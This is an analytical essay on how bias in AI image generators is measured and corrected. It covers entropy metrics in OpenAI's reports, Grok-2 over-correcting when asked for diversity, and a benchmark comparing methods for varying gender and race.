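Entropy measures how mixed a set of pictures is. For two genders it is

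H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is men's share. It ranges from 0, when everyone has the same gender, to 1 for an even split. If men are 79% of the people pictured, H is about 0.74, yet OpenAI reports 0.27.

The two numbers are compatible if OpenAI calculated the entropy for each prompt and then took the average. For example, if 79 of 100 prompts always produced men and the other 21 always produced women, all the pictures together would be 79% male, with an entropy of 0.74. But each prompt would have an entropy of 0 because it never produced a mix, so the average would also be 0. If every prompt instead produced 79% men, the average would be 0.74.

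The reported 0.27 is closer to the value for a generator that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Knowing the prompt removes about 64% of the uncertainty about gender, since (0.74 − 0.27) / 0.74 ≈ 0.64. Contreras found a similar pattern in GPT Image 1, the version of this generator for outside developers, which produced 96% men in stereotypically male professions and 16% men in stereotypically female ones. The total of 79% therefore doesn't show how strongly the generator stereotypes individual jobs.

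The share of prompts that produced both genders is a lenient measure, because one woman in 20 pictures is enough for a prompt to pass. If women appeared 3% of the time for every prompt, as they did in Bloomberg's pictures of judges, about 46% of prompts would pass (1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46). That matches 4o's score, although 4o's pictures were more mixed overall than in this example. A developer could therefore raise the score a lot while women remained rare.

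OpenAI wrote that its data "doesn't suggest there's a single 'correct' or ideal balance". But its measures favor equal shares, because it treats higher entropy as progress and entropy is highest when shares are equal. For the judge prompt, a generator that showed 34% women, matching their share of US judges, would score 0.92, while one that showed 50% would score 1. The company also said it eventually wants pictures to reflect the user's location, which would be another target.

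### Grok-2 and the cards of 2026

A general request for diversity can miss any sensible target. In the September 2025 test by Raza and colleagues, explicit diversity instructions raised women from 0% to 100% of the CEOs drawn by Grok-2, the image generator from Elon Musk's company xAI. The 100% figure comes from only ten pictures, so the true share could be as low as 72%, which is still far above both an equal split and women's share of the workforce.

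Grok-2's software engineers also went from no women to all women, and its athletes from no women to one in ten. FLUX.1-dev, by contrast, drew fewer women as CEOs when the prompt asked for diversity (33%, down from 56%), though ten pictures are too few to be sure of that drop. SDXL Turbo's nurses went from all white to all Black.

The likely reason is that one portrait can't be diverse. A generator asked for diversity ten separate times can satisfy each request by drawing someone other than the usual white man, and it can end up drawing ten women because it has no record of the earlier pictures. A program that picks the group at random, with odds of 34% or 50%, avoids this problem because the random choice provides the variation.

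OpenAI's two system cards from 2026 don't show whether its generators have improved. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, and the September card for Images 2.5 both report how often the system blocks pictures that break its rules. Neither card gives demographic results for underspecified prompts or repeats the historical accuracy test. In 2025, OpenAI called entropy and the share of mixed prompts key metrics for its progress.

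Images 2.0 has a mode that can reason and search the web before it draws. The mode could look up who took part in an event, much as the remedy Wan and colleagues tested does, but the April card doesn't report whether this makes historical pictures more accurate.

### Is the target at fault, or the way developers apply it?

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues came closest to separating the two explanations. Their benchmark has 60 prompts, of which 20 leave gender and race open ("CEO", "farmer"). The other 40 fix one of them through the word itself ("actress"), an institution's rules ("pope") or history. The team generated 100 pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and tried several ways of making the people more varied.

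One method steered every picture towards a random gender and race, whatever the prompt said. It made the CEOs more varied but also changed the gender and race of the popes. In another version, the language model Llama 3 first identified which attributes the prompt left open, and the program steered only those. This version produced fewer people of the wrong gender or race and more of the expected variety. Adding Llama's suggestions to the prompt worked best, and improved on the unaltered generator in both respects.

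This is good evidence that Google's explanation was broadly right. The random steering aimed for the same variety in both versions, and most of the harm disappeared when the program checked the prompt first. But the test used only 60 prompts, and its scores record which groups appear, not how often, so a good score for "CEO" doesn't show that women reached any particular share.

A generator can be accurate about popes and still show a varied mix of judges. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) proves a trade-off between factuality and fairness, but the two conflict when both standards apply to the same question. For example, no generator can show both 34% and 50% women for "a judge", or show popes of both genders and be accurate.

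The choice of target still affects how much damage a mistake does. Suppose a program recognises 95% of the prompts that fix a person's gender and gives the rest even odds of showing a man or a woman. The wrong gender will then appear in 2.5% of the pictures for those prompts. If the prompts fixed race instead, and the program chose equally among four groups, the figure would be 3.75%. A target based on the people described doesn't require the program to recognise these prompts, since women are 0% of popes. But the system has to use the right population, and DALL·E 2's world population weights would have failed on popes as badly as equal shares.

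Grok-2's CEO images failed in a different way. The prompt didn't specify gender, so checking whether it did would have changed nothing. The instruction set no target share of women, which a developer can fix by choosing one and counting the women in the resulting images.

The hardest prompts only partly determine who should appear. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues classify "president of the United States" as male because no woman has held the office. That is right for a history lesson, but a novelist who wants a fictional president may prefer a woman. They also list "olympic medal winner" among the prompts that determine race, although medal winners come from every continent. Better knowledge of history would correct the medal winner example but not the president one, where the system has to work out whether the user wants a real president or an imagined one.
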